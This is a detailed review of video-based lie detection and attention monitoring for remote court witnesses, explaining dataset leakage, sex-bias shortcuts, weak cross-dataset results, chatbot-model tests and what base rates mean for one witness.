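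Overlap can even lower a score. If a suspect tells the truth in one clip and lies in another, recognising the suspect may lead the program to the wrong answer. Research on deepfakes (synthetic or altered videos of real people) has measured both effects. In *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), researchers removed fake training videos that showed the same pairs of people as the test fakes. One detector's AUC was then 76%, compared with 82% when they removed fakes at random. But removing the real videos used to make the test fakes raised the AUC by one to four percentage points.

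Speaker overlap is one way information leaks between training and testing, a problem that also affects other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan found such leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026).

### How two teams divided their recordings

*Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem. The researchers filmed 100 people while an animated border guard asked them 12 questions about a trip and a packed suitcase. Half answered as themselves, and half pretended to be someone described in a fake profile. Software turned each second of video into 36 measurements of the eyes and face, which produced about 255,000 examples.

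Each person in this experiment either lied or told the truth, but not both. If seconds from the same interview had been used for both training and testing, a program that recognised the person would have been right every time. Khan and colleagues pointed out this danger and made sure that nobody's data appeared in both sets. They trained on 80 people and tested on the other 20, ten times with different groups. Their best classifier averaged 78% accuracy, with results between 73% and 84%. Counted second by second, its hit rate was 72% and its false positive rate was 16%.

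This result is much more believable than 99.8%, but it may not measure lying. The deceptive group had to remember a stranger's details, while the truthful group talked about their own plans. The program may have learned to recognise people recalling a script. An honest witness trying to remember a contract's details could look much the same.

Khan and colleagues also concluded that eye movements were especially revealing. They ranked the measurements with principal component analysis, which finds where data vary most without using the truth and lie labels. A high rank therefore shows that the eye measurements varied a lot, but not that they varied with lying. Dropping the 12 lowest-ranked measurements left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that those 12 added little but doesn't show that the eyes alone would be enough.

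Tsuchiya, Hatano and Nishiyama (2023), in *Detecting deception using machine learning with facial expressions and pulse rate*, studied only four male graduate students, aged 23 to 25. Each talked about a series of pictures and lied whenever he liked, while a webcam filmed his face and a smartwatch measured his pulse. Afterwards he watched the recording and said which statements had been lies. The team trained a separate model for each student, and accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%.

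These models were tested only on students whose data had also been used to train them. The researchers divided each student's data into ten parts, trained on some and tested on the rest. The camera took 30 frames a second, and many of the measurements for each frame summarised the six seconds around it. If neighbouring frames were split between parts, the model would have trained on frames almost identical to those in the test.

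The study also had little footage of lying. The student with the highest score, 87%, contributed 2,025 deceptive frames, or about 68 seconds. The team counted a lie as lasting from three seconds before the student opened his mouth until five seconds after, so his data amount to little more than eight such periods.

Under that definition, the deceptive frames include the silence before a statement, whereas the comparison frames come from truthful speech and the later parts of long lies. A model could therefore do well by recognising that someone is about to speak, without detecting deception. Mouth size or shape was among the most useful measurements for two of the students, which fits this explanation. The researchers had also chosen the eight-second period partly because it gave better results in preliminary trials.

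Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the models again on role-played job interviews with the same students, and accuracy was 77% to 84%. This is their best evidence because the recordings were new. It suggests that the models had learned something about each student that lasted beyond one session, but it can't show whether what they learned was specific to lying or applies to anyone else. The most useful measurements differed between students, much as the muscle that indicated lying differed between people in the electrode study by Shuster and colleagues.

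*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) criticised the study for treating accurate predictions as proof that the face reveals deception. The objection is fair, although Tsuchiya and colleagues described their work as closer to a case study and wrote that rigorous results would need thousands of videos.

### Guessing from the speaker's sex

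Some scores stay high even when nobody in the test set appears in the training set. *Deception Detection in Videos* (Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports an AUC of 88% for courtroom speakers tested this way, and 92% when the system also used expressions that people had marked by hand. This is better evidence than a score from a random split, but a program can still use a shortcut that works on people it has not seen, such as the speaker's sex in the Real-life Trial dataset.

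Mambreyan's *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* gives the number of clips for each sex and the percentage labelled as lies.

| Speaker | Labelled lies | Labelled truths | Total clips | Share labelled lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49 | 27 | 76 | 64.5% |
| Men | 12 | 33 | 45 | 26.7% |
| Total | 61 | 60 | 121 | 50.4% |

A program that labels every woman as lying and every man as truthful correctly classifies 49 of the women's clips and 33 of the men's. It misclassifies every honest woman and every lying man, yet its accuracy is 68% (82 of 121 clips).

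Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, checked whether a real classifier could exploit this. They trained a program to predict the speaker's sex, then counted each prediction of "female" as "lie" and each prediction of "male" as "truth". For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the truth and lie labels.

One set of tests used the facial expressions and gestures that annotators had recorded as most frequent over each whole clip, such as smiling or raised eyebrows, although Mambreyan calls these micro-expressions. Across seven types of classifier, the programs trained on sex were right 60 to 65% of the time, compared with 72 to 78% for those trained on lies.

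Another test used the paths of points moving through the picture. The sex predictor was more accurate than the ordinary classifier (64.6% compared with 57.4%) but had a lower AUC (59.3% compared with 69.3%). The ordinary classifier was therefore better at ranking lies above truths, even though its final verdicts were wrong more often.

Mambreyan and Punskaya concluded that bias in the datasets could explain the recent results. Sex alone can't explain scores above 90%, because even a system that identified every speaker's sex correctly would reach only 68% accuracy in detecting lies. Something else must contribute, such as speaker overlap, another shortcut or a real sign of lying. A real sign is less likely, because when the researchers tested the leading techniques on a dataset without this bias, the results were no better than chance. The lies in that dataset may have been harder to see,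 but a system that was really 99% accurate should have detected some of them.

Mambreyan and Punskaya found a sex bias in Bag-of-Lies as well as in the courtroom clips. In Bag-of-Lies, 35 volunteers described pictures and chose when to lie.

Much of the courtroom bias seems to come from counting the same people repeatedly. With one label per person, Şen and colleagues had 23 women, 11 of them labelled deceptive, and 36 men, 13 of them labelled deceptive. Labelling every woman deceptive and every man truthful would be right for 34 of the 59 people (58%), slightly worse than labelling everyone truthful (59%).

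This makes the results of Şen and colleagues more informative than most others on the dataset. Their fully automatic system judged nearly 73% of people correctly, and a version that relied partly on human annotations judged about 83% correctly. Neither figure can come from the sex rule alone or from seeing the same speaker in training. But both systems used the voice and the words as well as the face, so the results don't show what the face contributes.

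Other shortcuts could remain even then. Many deceptive clips show defendants, and many truthful ones show witnesses. These groups may sit in different places, face different cameras and feel different kinds of pressure. Exonerated people on a charity's website may speak in yet another setting. Clip length can also help a program guess. In the related collection by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, truthful clips averaged 33 seconds and deceptive ones 22.

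### Checks that expose an inflated score

A high score can be misleading if anyone in the test also appeared in training, so this is the most useful thing to check. All of a person's clips should be in either training or the test, and preferably so should all clips from the same trial, because a courtroom can be as recognisable as a face. Altered copies should stay with their originals for the same reason. Camara and colleagues doubled their data by adding a mirror image of every clip. If a clip is in the test and its mirror image is in training, the program has already been trained on a nearly identical clip with the correct answer attached.

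Researchers should also compare lie detectors with deliberately crude programs that each use only one cue, such as the speaker's sex, the length of the clip, or the background with the face covered. On the full Real-life Trial dataset, a lie detector needs to beat 68%, not 50%, before its accuracy is evidence that it can detect lying. Researchers should publish its false positive rate separately for women and men, since a detector with a respectable average can still label every honest woman a liar.

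Accuracy on a small test can be high by chance. A fifth of the Real-life Trial dataset is about 24 clips. A system that gets 22 right has an accuracy of 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 99%, even if every clip shows a different person. Using thousands of frames from those clips doesn't make the estimate more certain, because frames of the same person are not independent.

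Luck matters more when a team tries many models and reports the best. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) pooled 3,653 models that judge people's words, drawn from only 97 datasets, or about 38 models per dataset. If 38 programs guess at random on 24 clips, the best will typically get about 17 right, or 71%. A team can avoid this by choosing its model and threshold first, then testing once on unused clips. Those verbal models had a pooled accuracy of 74%, so a score of 98% from facial cues should prompt a close look at the test.

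A high accuracy may also fail to hold when other researchers test the system or when it is tested on other recordings. Constâncio and colleagues' review lists a system named LieNet with an accuracy of 97%. Huang and colleagues list it at 67% on Real-life Trial, although the two figures may come from different test conditions. Their own method scored 88% on the courtroom clips but averaged only 60% when they trained it on two collections and tested it on a third.

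## How well do the systems work on people and settings they have not seen?

The systems are usually only a little better than guessing on new people and settings. When researchers train a system on some collections of recordings and test it on another, accuracy mostly falls between 50 and 60%. The best published results are just above 70%. These figures matter more to a court than the ones above 90%, because a witness on a video link and the room they are in are always new to the system.

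In a cross-dataset test, a program is trained on one collection of clips and tested on another. This is harder than testing it on new speakers from the same collection, because the camera, the lighting, the kind of lie and the method of labelling all change along with the speaker. It also stops many shortcuts from working. If most of the women in the first collection are labelled as lying and most of the women in the second are not, a program that has learned to label women as lying will not score better for it on the second.

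A low score on new video isn't enough to tell why a program did poorly. The program may have learned a shortcut, or it may have learned real signs of lying that differ between a courtroom and a game show. The new video may also be too poor to measure accurately.

### The 2024 benchmark

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this kind on video and sound in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*. They used four collections, including two already described, Real-life Trial (courtroom clips) and Bag-of-Lies (volunteers describing pictures). In MU3D, from Miami University, 80 people each describe someone they like and someone they dislike, once truthfully and once falsely. Box of Lies comes from a game on *The Tonight Show* in which a celebrity describes a hidden object and the opponent guesses whether the description is true.

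The team trained each system on one collection and tested it on all of another. They used Box of Lies only for testing, because changes of camera angle made much of its footage unusable and only 101 clips remained after cleaning. The table shows the results for a network that classified images of the face.

| Tested on | Trained on the same collection | Trained on a different collection |
|---|---|---|
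| Real-life Trial | 70% | 51% (Bag-of-Lies), 58% (MU3D) |
| Bag-of-Lies | 58% | 52% (Real-life Trial), 52% (MU3D) |
| MU3D | 55% | 51% (Real-life Trial), 51% (Bag-of-Lies) |

Accuracy fell most on the courtroom clips, from 70% to as little as 51%. These clips also have a known sex bias, so some of the 70% may have had nothing to do with lying. On the two laboratory collections, the network was only slightly better than guessing even when trained on clips from the same laboratory. Its accuracy there had little room to fall, and new settings are not its only problem.

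A simpler network that used only OpenFace's action units and gaze angles averaged 54.8% accuracy across nine pairings of training and test collections. Combining face images, action units, apparent emotion and sound raised the best average to 58.6%. Training on two or three collections at once raised it to 60.8%, in a version that used no sound, but three collections were no better than two.

Even those averages slightly overstate the systems' accuracy. One score, 58.42% (59 of 101 clips), appears more than 30 times in the results for Box of Lies, from systems with quite different designs. Most likely, 59 of the clips have the same label and many of the systems gave that answer for all or nearly all the clips. If so, a program that gave one fixed answer per collection would average about 55% on the tests that produced the 60.8%, and the systems' real gain is closer to six points than eleven.

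The 60.8% is also the best result from dozens of combinations of inputs and training methods that Guo and colleagues compared on the same test clips. On 101 clips, a program that guesses will often score anywhere between 40 and 60%. Guo and colleagues called the general performance "unsatisfactory".

Later systems have improved on this only slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested DeceptionX on each of three collections, and its accuracy ranged from 61 to 70%. Its average accuracy fell to 57% when they trained it on two collections and tested it on the third. Huang and colleagues' similar system averaged 60%. LieNet, which has a listed accuracy of 97%, averaged 53% in the same test.

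### Two competitions

A competition is a better check than a team's own experiment, because the organisers run the final test. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition for deception detection across datasets. Entrants trained their systems on Real-life Trial, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, and 21 teams submitted results. The winning team's accuracy was 62.4%, and the next two teams reached 60.4% and 58.9%.

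The 2026 competition added Box of Lies to the training material and drew 18 teams for the deception task. The winning team had a language model interpret descriptions of the action units and reached 71.35%, while the next two teams reached 57.62% and 57.22%. A gap of nearly 14 points between first and second place is unusual, so it would be useful to test the winning system on other recordings.

Zhu and colleagues say that the first stage used 382 clips from DOLOS, a collection taken from a British comedy game show. The published scores come from the second stage, and the organisers don't name its test set. It can't have been those 382 clips, because one published score falls between the 71.20% that 272 correct answers would give and the 71.47% that 273 would give. Lin and colleagues don't name their final test set either, so outsiders can't judge how much either test differed from the training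 material or how closely it resembled a witness in a hearing.

### What an F1 score of 7.69 means

The organisers also published an F1 score for each team, and the runner-up's in 2026 was only 7.69 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accusations that are correct) and the hit rate, an average that stays low if either measure is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

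The same number can be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × lies caught / (2 × lies caught + all errors)

We can use this second form to work out how many lies the runner-up's system caught. Its accuracy was 57.62%, so it misjudged about 424 of every 1,000 clips. With that many errors, an F1 of 7.69% means it caught only about 18 lies. The other 558 or so clips it judged correctly were true statements.

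The winning system was tested on the same clips and, by the same arithmetic, caught about 254 lies per 1,000 clips. There were at least that many lies to catch, so the runner-up missed at least 93% of the lies. The third-placed system had an F1 of 11.31 and almost the same accuracy as the runner-up. Both results are what one would expect from systems that answered "truthful" nearly every time on a test where about 57% of the clips were true. A program that always answered "truthful", without analysing the video, could probably have matched the accuracy of 57.62%.

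This reading assumes that the organisers calculated F1 as they defined it. They labelled truthful clips 1, and some software treats that label as the class to be detected. If theirs did, the same argument applies with truths and lies swapped, and the runner-up classified nearly every clip as a lie.

The 2025 scores obscure a similar trade-off between catching lies and recognising truths. They fit a test set of exactly 599 clips, on which the winner caught 88 lies and recognised 286 truths. The runner-up caught 157 lies, nearly twice as many, but recognised only 205 truths. The competition ranked entries by accuracy, so the system that missed more lies won. A border agency and a criminal court might well prefer different systems.

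### The highest score on unseen courtroom clips

*ThinkDeception* (2026) reports cross-dataset results almost as high as the 2026 winner's, and it names its test collections. The researchers trained a language model on the DOLOS and MDPE collections, then tested it on courtroom and Box of Lies recordings left out of training. The model examines the words, face and voice in turn and looks for conflicts between them. It scored 71.2% on the courtroom clips and 69.4% on Box of Lies, compared with about 77% on the collections used in training.

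LCUNet, the system that won the 2025 competition, scored 59.3% and 48.2% in the same comparison.

The courtroom result is unlikely to be luck alone, since the margin of error with 121 clips is about eight points either way. But the model also had the speakers' words, and the test doesn't show how much of the result came from words and how much from faces. The Box of Lies figure is harder to interpret. In the original version of that collection, 862 of the 1,049 statements are lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would score 82%. If the researchers used that version, 69% is a poor result.

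### Do game-show lies teach a system about courtroom lies?

Researchers can easily film harmless lies, but lies told in court are rare and hard to verify. This shortage of data would matter much less if a system could learn from harmless lies and then detect lies in court. Camara and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a video-only network, using 93 rounds of Box of Lies and the 110 courtroom clips they had kept.

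| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom | Courtroom | 68.6% |
| Game show | Game show | 55.9% |
| Game show | Courtroom | 58.6% |
| Courtroom | Game show | 44.1% |
| Both | Courtroom | 56.8% |
| Both | Game show | 62.9% |

The network trained on game-show lies correctly classified 58.6% of the courtroom clips. Camara and colleagues concluded that a system could "acceptably" be trained on low-stakes lies to detect high-stakes ones, but warned that this might not hold for other datasets.

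A network trained on game-show lies scored 58.6% on 110 courtroom clips. This is just within the range expected from chance, since a program that guesses would score between 41 and 59% in 95% of such tests. Oddly, the network did worse on game-show clips, where it barely beat the 54% that a program would score by always answering "lie".

The speaker's sex may explain much of the rest of the table. In these courtroom clips, 65% of the women's statements are labelled lies, compared with 21% of the men's. The pattern is reversed in the game-show clips, with 47% for women and 60% for men. A program that labelled all women's statements as lies and all men's as true would score 70% on the courtroom clips and 43% on the game-show clips. The network trained on courtroom clips scored 69% and 44%.

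That match doesn't prove that the network was reacting to sex, but it means the figures are no evidence that it was reacting to anything else. A reaction to sex would also explain why adding game-show clips to the training made the network worse in the courtroom, because the two biases would partly cancel out.

The program trained on game-show clips can't have reached 58.6% on the courtroom clips by labelling men as liars, since that would have scored only 30%. The 58.6% could reflect some real sign of lying, but it is too close to chance to show that it does.

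Guo and colleagues' results were also discouraging: when they trained systems on both laboratory collections and tested them on the courtroom collection, accuracy ranged from 44 to 69%, depending on the inputs and the training method. Someone installing a system for a hearing could not count on the highest figure, because they would have to choose a version beforehand, without the labels that let a developer pick out the best one afterwards.

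Even a clear failure to transfer wouldn't show that high-stakes lies look different, because the game show also has studio lighting, celebrities and a laughing audience, which the courtroom footage lacks. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers would have to film the same people in the same room telling both high-stakes and low-stakes lies.

### General-purpose models

Chatbot models that accept video have not been trained specifically to detect lies, so almost any recording is a new test for them. The table shows how accurate several were when researchers simply showed them clips and asked whether the speaker was lying. A dash means the researchers reported no result for that collection.

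| Model | Released | Tested by | Real-life Trial | Bag-of-Lies | MU3D | DOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2024 | Miah and colleagues | 52.1% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Qwen2-VL | 2024 | Miah and colleagues | 51.2% | – | 50.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Huang and colleagues | – | 57.1% | 54.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | – | 50.6% | 50.2% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | *ThinkDeception* | 39.5% | – | – | 51.7% |
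| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | – | 53.4% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | December 2025 | *ThinkDeception* | 48.4% | – | – | 60.2% |

The two GPT-4o rows cover the same model and the same collections, yet their results differ by between four and seven points. Huang and colleagues gave the model only the video, while Zhang and colleagues added the sound, and the instructions may also have differed. When results vary this much between laboratories, a three-point gap between two models means very little.

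LLaVA-NeXT-Video had an accuracy of 50.0% on MU3D and an F1 of 33.3, averaged over the two labels. A program that gives every clip in a balanced collection the same answer gets exactly these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.5% on the courtroom clips, and guessing would rarely produce a score that low. The model seems to have classified clips as lies based on something that, in this collection, went with telling the truth.

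Transcripts helped the models more than video did. When Miah and colleagues added a transcript to the video given to the two 2024 video models, their accuracy on the courtroom clips rose to about 64%. GPT-4o scored highest of the language models in that study, reaching 79.6% with transcripts and a few labelled examples but no video. Some of the clips come from famous trials, so the training data of a model trained on the web may include the outcomes of those cases. That would help the model predict the labels for these clips but wouldn't help it judge a new witness.

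Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, studied how such a model makes mistakes. In 12 studies, they had gemini-1.5-flash, a small model from 2024, play more than 19,000 invented characters and judge recordings of real people. Because one model produced all the answers, the 19,000 characters are not independent judges.

Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that in one study, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Its accuracy on lies is misleading on its own, because it also labelled about four in five truths as lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be 52.7%.

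The model's bias changed with the setting. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, it classified 71.7% of the statements as true and reached its best accuracy, 57.7%. When people were questioned about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of them as having cheated and lied about it. In another set of interviews, where human judges are right more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% once the mix of liars and truth-tellers was realistic. Most people in a realistic mix are honest, but the model classified nearly everyone as lying.

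The newest general-purpose models in these tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6V, are about a year old. Models have improved a great deal since then, so we can't infer from these results how well a model from late 2026 would do. It would probably detect more of what happens in a clip, but that helps only to the extent that faces contain signs of lying.

### What a score means for one witness

Suppose a court uses a system as good as the 2026 winner, and it marks the witness's answer about the signature as deceptive. The chance that she lied depends on both the system's accuracy and how common lies are among such answers, so it is not necessarily 71%.

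Bayes' rule gives the probability that the court wants. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

P(lie, given a "deceptive" verdict) = *h* × *b* / ( *h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*) )

The competition results don't include the winner's hit rate (*h*) or false positive rate (*f*). The simplest assumption is that the system was equally accurate on lies and truths, which would make *h* 71% and *f* 29%. Its accuracy and F1 score are consistent with this if about 36% of the test clips were lies.

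If witnesses give 1,000 answers and 100 of them are lies, the system flags 71 of the lies and 261 of the 900 true answers. Only 71 of the 332 flagged answers, or 21%, are lies. The table gives the same calculation for other base rates and for two weaker systems. One has 60% accuracy, close to the best average in the 2024 benchmark. The other has the error rates that Markowitz and Levine found in the study with the 85.8% result.

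| Share of answers that are lies | Hit rate 71%, false positives 29% | Hit rate 60%, false positives 40% | Hit rate 85.8%, false positives 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| 20% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| 50% | 71% | 60% | 52% |

Each percentage in the last three columns is the chance that a "deceptive" verdict is right. It equals the system's accuracy only for the first two systems in the bottom row, where half the answers are lies. The third system catches the most lies but is the least informative. If one answer in ten is a lie, its "deceptive" verdict raises the probability that an answer is a lie from 10% to 11%.

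The assumption about the winner's error rates makes little difference. The published scores would also fit a system that makes fewer accusations, with a hit rate of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 20%. At a base rate of 10%, its accusations would be right 25% of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how often witnesses lie, and the rate must vary with the witness and the question. A judge who thinks a witness is probably honest should still think so after the system flags her answer as deceptive, but the same flag will seem to confirm the suspicions of a judge who already doubts her.

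### Twenty answers

Witnesses answer many questions, so false positives add up. If a witness gives twenty truthful answers, a system with a 29% false positive rate will flag about six of them (20 × 0.29 = 5.8). If errors on different answers are independent, the chance that none of the twenty is flagged is 0.71²⁰, or about one in 940.

A defender of the system could reply that the court should look at the total number of flags, not at single flags. A witness who lied in all twenty answers would collect about 14, compared with about six for a truthful witness. This argument holds if the answers are independent. Each flag then multiplies the odds of lying by 0.71 / 0.29, or about 2.45, and each unflagged answer divides them by the same amount. If the system flags 12 answers and does not flag the other eight, the net effect is four multiplications, which raise the odds about 36 times. A witness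 who began with a 10% chance of being a liar (odds of 1 to 9) would end with an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1).

Independence here means that, once we know whether each answer is true, an error on one answer doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. This is unlikely to hold for twenty answers from the same witness. If the system flags her because her brow is naturally low, or because counsel's picture is on her second monitor, the same cause will be present at the next question. In the extreme case, the system flags 29% of honest witnesses on every answer and the rest on none. The average is still 5.8 flags per honest witness, but twenty verdicts carry no more information than one. An honest witness with a low brow would be flagged on all twenty answers, and a court that assumed independence would treat this as overwhelming proof that she was lying.

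Developers could show how much errors cluster around particular people by publishing results for each person as well as for each clip. The competition reports and the benchmark give only totals.

Counting flags also assumes that a witness lies in every answer or in none. Someone who lies about the signature may well tell the truth about her name and her job. If one of her twenty answers is a lie, the system will still flag about six, and each flagged answer has only an 11% chance of being the lie.

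## Can the same signals show that a witness has stopped paying attention or is reading answers?

Software can recognise closed eyelids well and a long look away fairly well, but it does only slightly better than guessing at detecting whether someone who faces the screen is listening. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether it can detect a witness reading answers.

Detecting whether a witness is drowsy, looking away from the screen, daydreaming or reading answers involves four different tasks. A witness who is daydreaming may still look straight at counsel's picture, and one who is reading answers from notes or a second screen may be concentrating hard.

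### Drowsiness

The best-tested sign of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are more than 80% closed. According to Abe's *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (2023), researchers introduced it for drivers in 1994.

For example, a one-minute video of a witness at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames. If she blinks 20 times and her eyelids are more than 80% closed for three frames of each blink, that is 60 frames, a PERCLOS of 4%. In a minute of video after lunch, she blinks as often, but her eyes also close slowly three times, for two seconds each. Those closures add 150 frames, which raises her PERCLOS to 14% (210 of 1,500).

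The two figures depend on what counts as a closed eye. Some researchers leave out quick blinks, which would change them to 0% and 10%. Others count an eye as closed when it is 70 or 75% shut, which would raise the original figures.

In a 1998 experiment that Abe describes, ten healthy adults stayed awake for 42 hours while repeatedly taking a reaction-time test. PERCLOS tracked their missed responses better than brain waves or blinking did. It also rises when sleepy people respond to sounds, so it reflects a general loss of alertness and not just an inability to see with closed eyes. That makes it relevant to witnesses, who mainly have to listen.

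PERCLOS doesn't work for everyone, though. In one study on a closed driving track, it rose in 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 after 29 hours without sleep, but did not change in 17 drivers aged 50 to 65. In another study, two devices measured the same 22 sleep-deprived people, and only one device registered an increase. Abe also warns that PERCLOS may miss inattention unrelated to falling asleep.

### How accurate is driver monitoring?

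Most of the evidence on detecting drowsiness by camera comes from driving. Many systems start with the eye aspect ratio, which is roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width. If the opening is 30 pixels wide and 9 pixels high, the ratio is 0.30. When the lids nearly close and the height drops to 2 pixels, the ratio falls to about 0.07.

A closed eye is easier to recognise than inattention. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) reports 99.1% accuracy at telling open eyes from closed ones. It also reports that fixed cut-offs for eye and mouth openness often fail because faces differ, and that setting them for each driver beforehand improved accuracy by two to three percentage points.

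Detection with an ordinary webcam is a little less accurate. In *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025), a system tested on ten people at a computer was right about eye closure 92% of the time. Its false alarms came mostly when people covered part of the face or looked down. A witness looks down to read a document on the desk, so such a system could wrongly flag reading as sleepiness.

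Detecting drowsiness is harder than detecting closed eyes. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection* (Salas Yupanqui, Llanque Tipo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. The ten systems in its main comparison had accuracies between 94% and 99.9%. But the reviewers found no figure for how often a system missed a drowsy driver, and only seven of the studies used more than one of the main public collections of recordings.

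Many of these scores may have the same weakness as the highest scores for lie detection, which is that the same person can appear in both the training and test data. Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) removed that overlap in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*. They used 65,929 frames of four drivers from a public collection, trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each driver.

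The version the researchers analysed most closely averaged 55.6% accuracy. Always answering "drowsy" would have scored 53.0%, and this version beat that for only two of the four drivers. Another team had reported 96.2% on the same dataset, but without clearly separating the drivers used for training from those used for testing.

Overlap may not explain the whole gap. Ajayi and colleagues gave their system only measurements of how open the eyes were, while the other team used the full video. Four drivers are also too few to show how well such systems work in general.

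Carmakers' systems have had far more development, but the public can't compare their accuracy. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, found no published evaluations that used a standard test. The closest substitute is a set of targets from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars. From 2026 it recommends that systems detect at least 40% of episodes of drowsiness or sleep and give no more than one false drowsiness alarm in two hours of driving. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers use spot checks and a drive on the road to verify the manufacturer's own evidence.

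A system that only just met those targets could miss six drowsy episodes in ten. Over a six-hour hearing, it could also give three false alarms about a witness who was wide awake. Those error rates are reasonable in a car, where a false alarm briefly annoys the driver, but in a hearing a false alarm could damage a witness's credibility.

### Looking away

Long looks away are easier to detect than drowsiness. Euro NCAP's target is to detect 80% of them, with no more than one false alarm in 20 hours. EU rules require a warning when a driver travelling at 50 km/h or more has looked down, for example at a phone, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds.

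The rules work because a car has a fixed layout. The manufacturer knows where the camera, windscreen and dashboard are, and a driver who stares at her lap is not watching the road. On a video link, the software has no information about where the witness has put counsel's picture or the documents. If the picture is on a second monitor, she will look away from the camera when she pays attention to counsel.

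Calibration can reduce the error in gaze tracking. Before the session, the person looks at a series of known points on the screen, and the software learns how her eyes appear for each. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of simulated job interviews, used a commercial webcam tracker that is calibrated this way. Its maker reports an error of 1.5 to 2 degrees, or about two centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, whereas OpenFace averaged nine degrees on laptop users. But the lower figure comes from the company itself, and the researchers had to remind people to keep their posture and lighting steady.

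Even perfect gaze tracking would not settle whether someone is paying attention. Deans and colleagues cite research in which drivers supervising partly automated cars often reacted late to a danger even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

### Mind-wandering

Researchers usually find out whether a person's attention has drifted by asking. For example, a student watches a recorded lecture, and every few minutes a message interrupts to ask whether she was thinking about something else. Researchers use her answer to label the video of her from the seconds before the interruption, then test whether a program can predict that label from her face or gaze. In other experiments, people press a key whenever they notice that their minds have wandered.

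*Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 types of model on 14 collections of recordings, always testing on people left out of training. Three of the collections combine interruptions with video or gaze data. The table shows the results for the model with the highest F1 score on each. The last column shows how often a program would be right if it always answered "attentive".

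| Recordings | People | Share of moments wandering | AUC | Accuracy | Always "attentive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, webcam video at home | 10 | 24% | 56% | 64% | 76% |
| New Hampshire, webcam gaze at home | 47 | 31% | 62% | 53% | 69% |
| Germany, eye tracker in a laboratory | 66 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 60% |
| Germany, video in a laboratory | 66 | 40% | 33% | 60% | 60% |

AUC is the fairer measure here, because the researchers chose models for catching lapses, even if that meant more false alarms. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so 62% means the gaze data contain a weak signal. The Korean result is very weak evidence, because testing on a tenth of ten people can have included only one or two of them.

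The 33% AUC for the German video is probably a mistake. The same model caught 74% of the lapses while wrongly flagging about half of the attentive moments, which would require an AUC of at least 37%. If the scale was reversed, the true figure would be 67%.

The New Hampshire recordings are the closest to a witness at home with a webcam. Based on the published rates, the model flagged about 67 of every 100 moments as lapses in attention. About 25 of those were real lapses and about 42 were not, and the model missed another five. It would therefore have flagged an attentive person 60% of the time.

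Better equipment helps only a little. Bodonhelyi and colleagues also recorded 56 people with a laboratory tracker that measures the eyes 1,000 times a second. The AUC was 67.5% for the 43 people whose data they used.

Higher figures elsewhere often come from testing on people whose data was also used in training. On a Chinese collection of brain-wave recordings, the original researchers reported an AUC of 87.6% when testing this way, while Bodonhelyi and colleagues got 59.1% on new people. Detection is harder still when the task changes as well as the people. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which video-based detection was 25% above chance within one collection and 14% above chance on another.

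The AUC on the German recordings was much higher, at 79%, when Bodonhelyi and colleagues used video from just after the interruption instead of just before it. They suggest that people behave differently as they return to the task. But only the wandering examples came from after an interruption, so the model could have learned to recognise someone who has just answered a pop-up question, whatever she was thinking about before.

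None of these people was giving evidence. In the benchmark, they read, watched lectures or did simple attention tests, often for long stretches in silence. A witness has to respond every few seconds, and if her mind wanders she may ask counsel to repeat the question, which would be better evidence of a lapse than the output of a detector with an AUC of 62%.

### Reading answers

When people read, their eyes follow a recognisable pattern, moving along a line of text in small jumps and then sweeping back to the start of the next line. The jumps run left to right in English and right to left in Arabic or Hebrew. *EmoFit* (2016), an early system for monitoring office workers, treated left-to-right movement as a sign that someone was reading an article.

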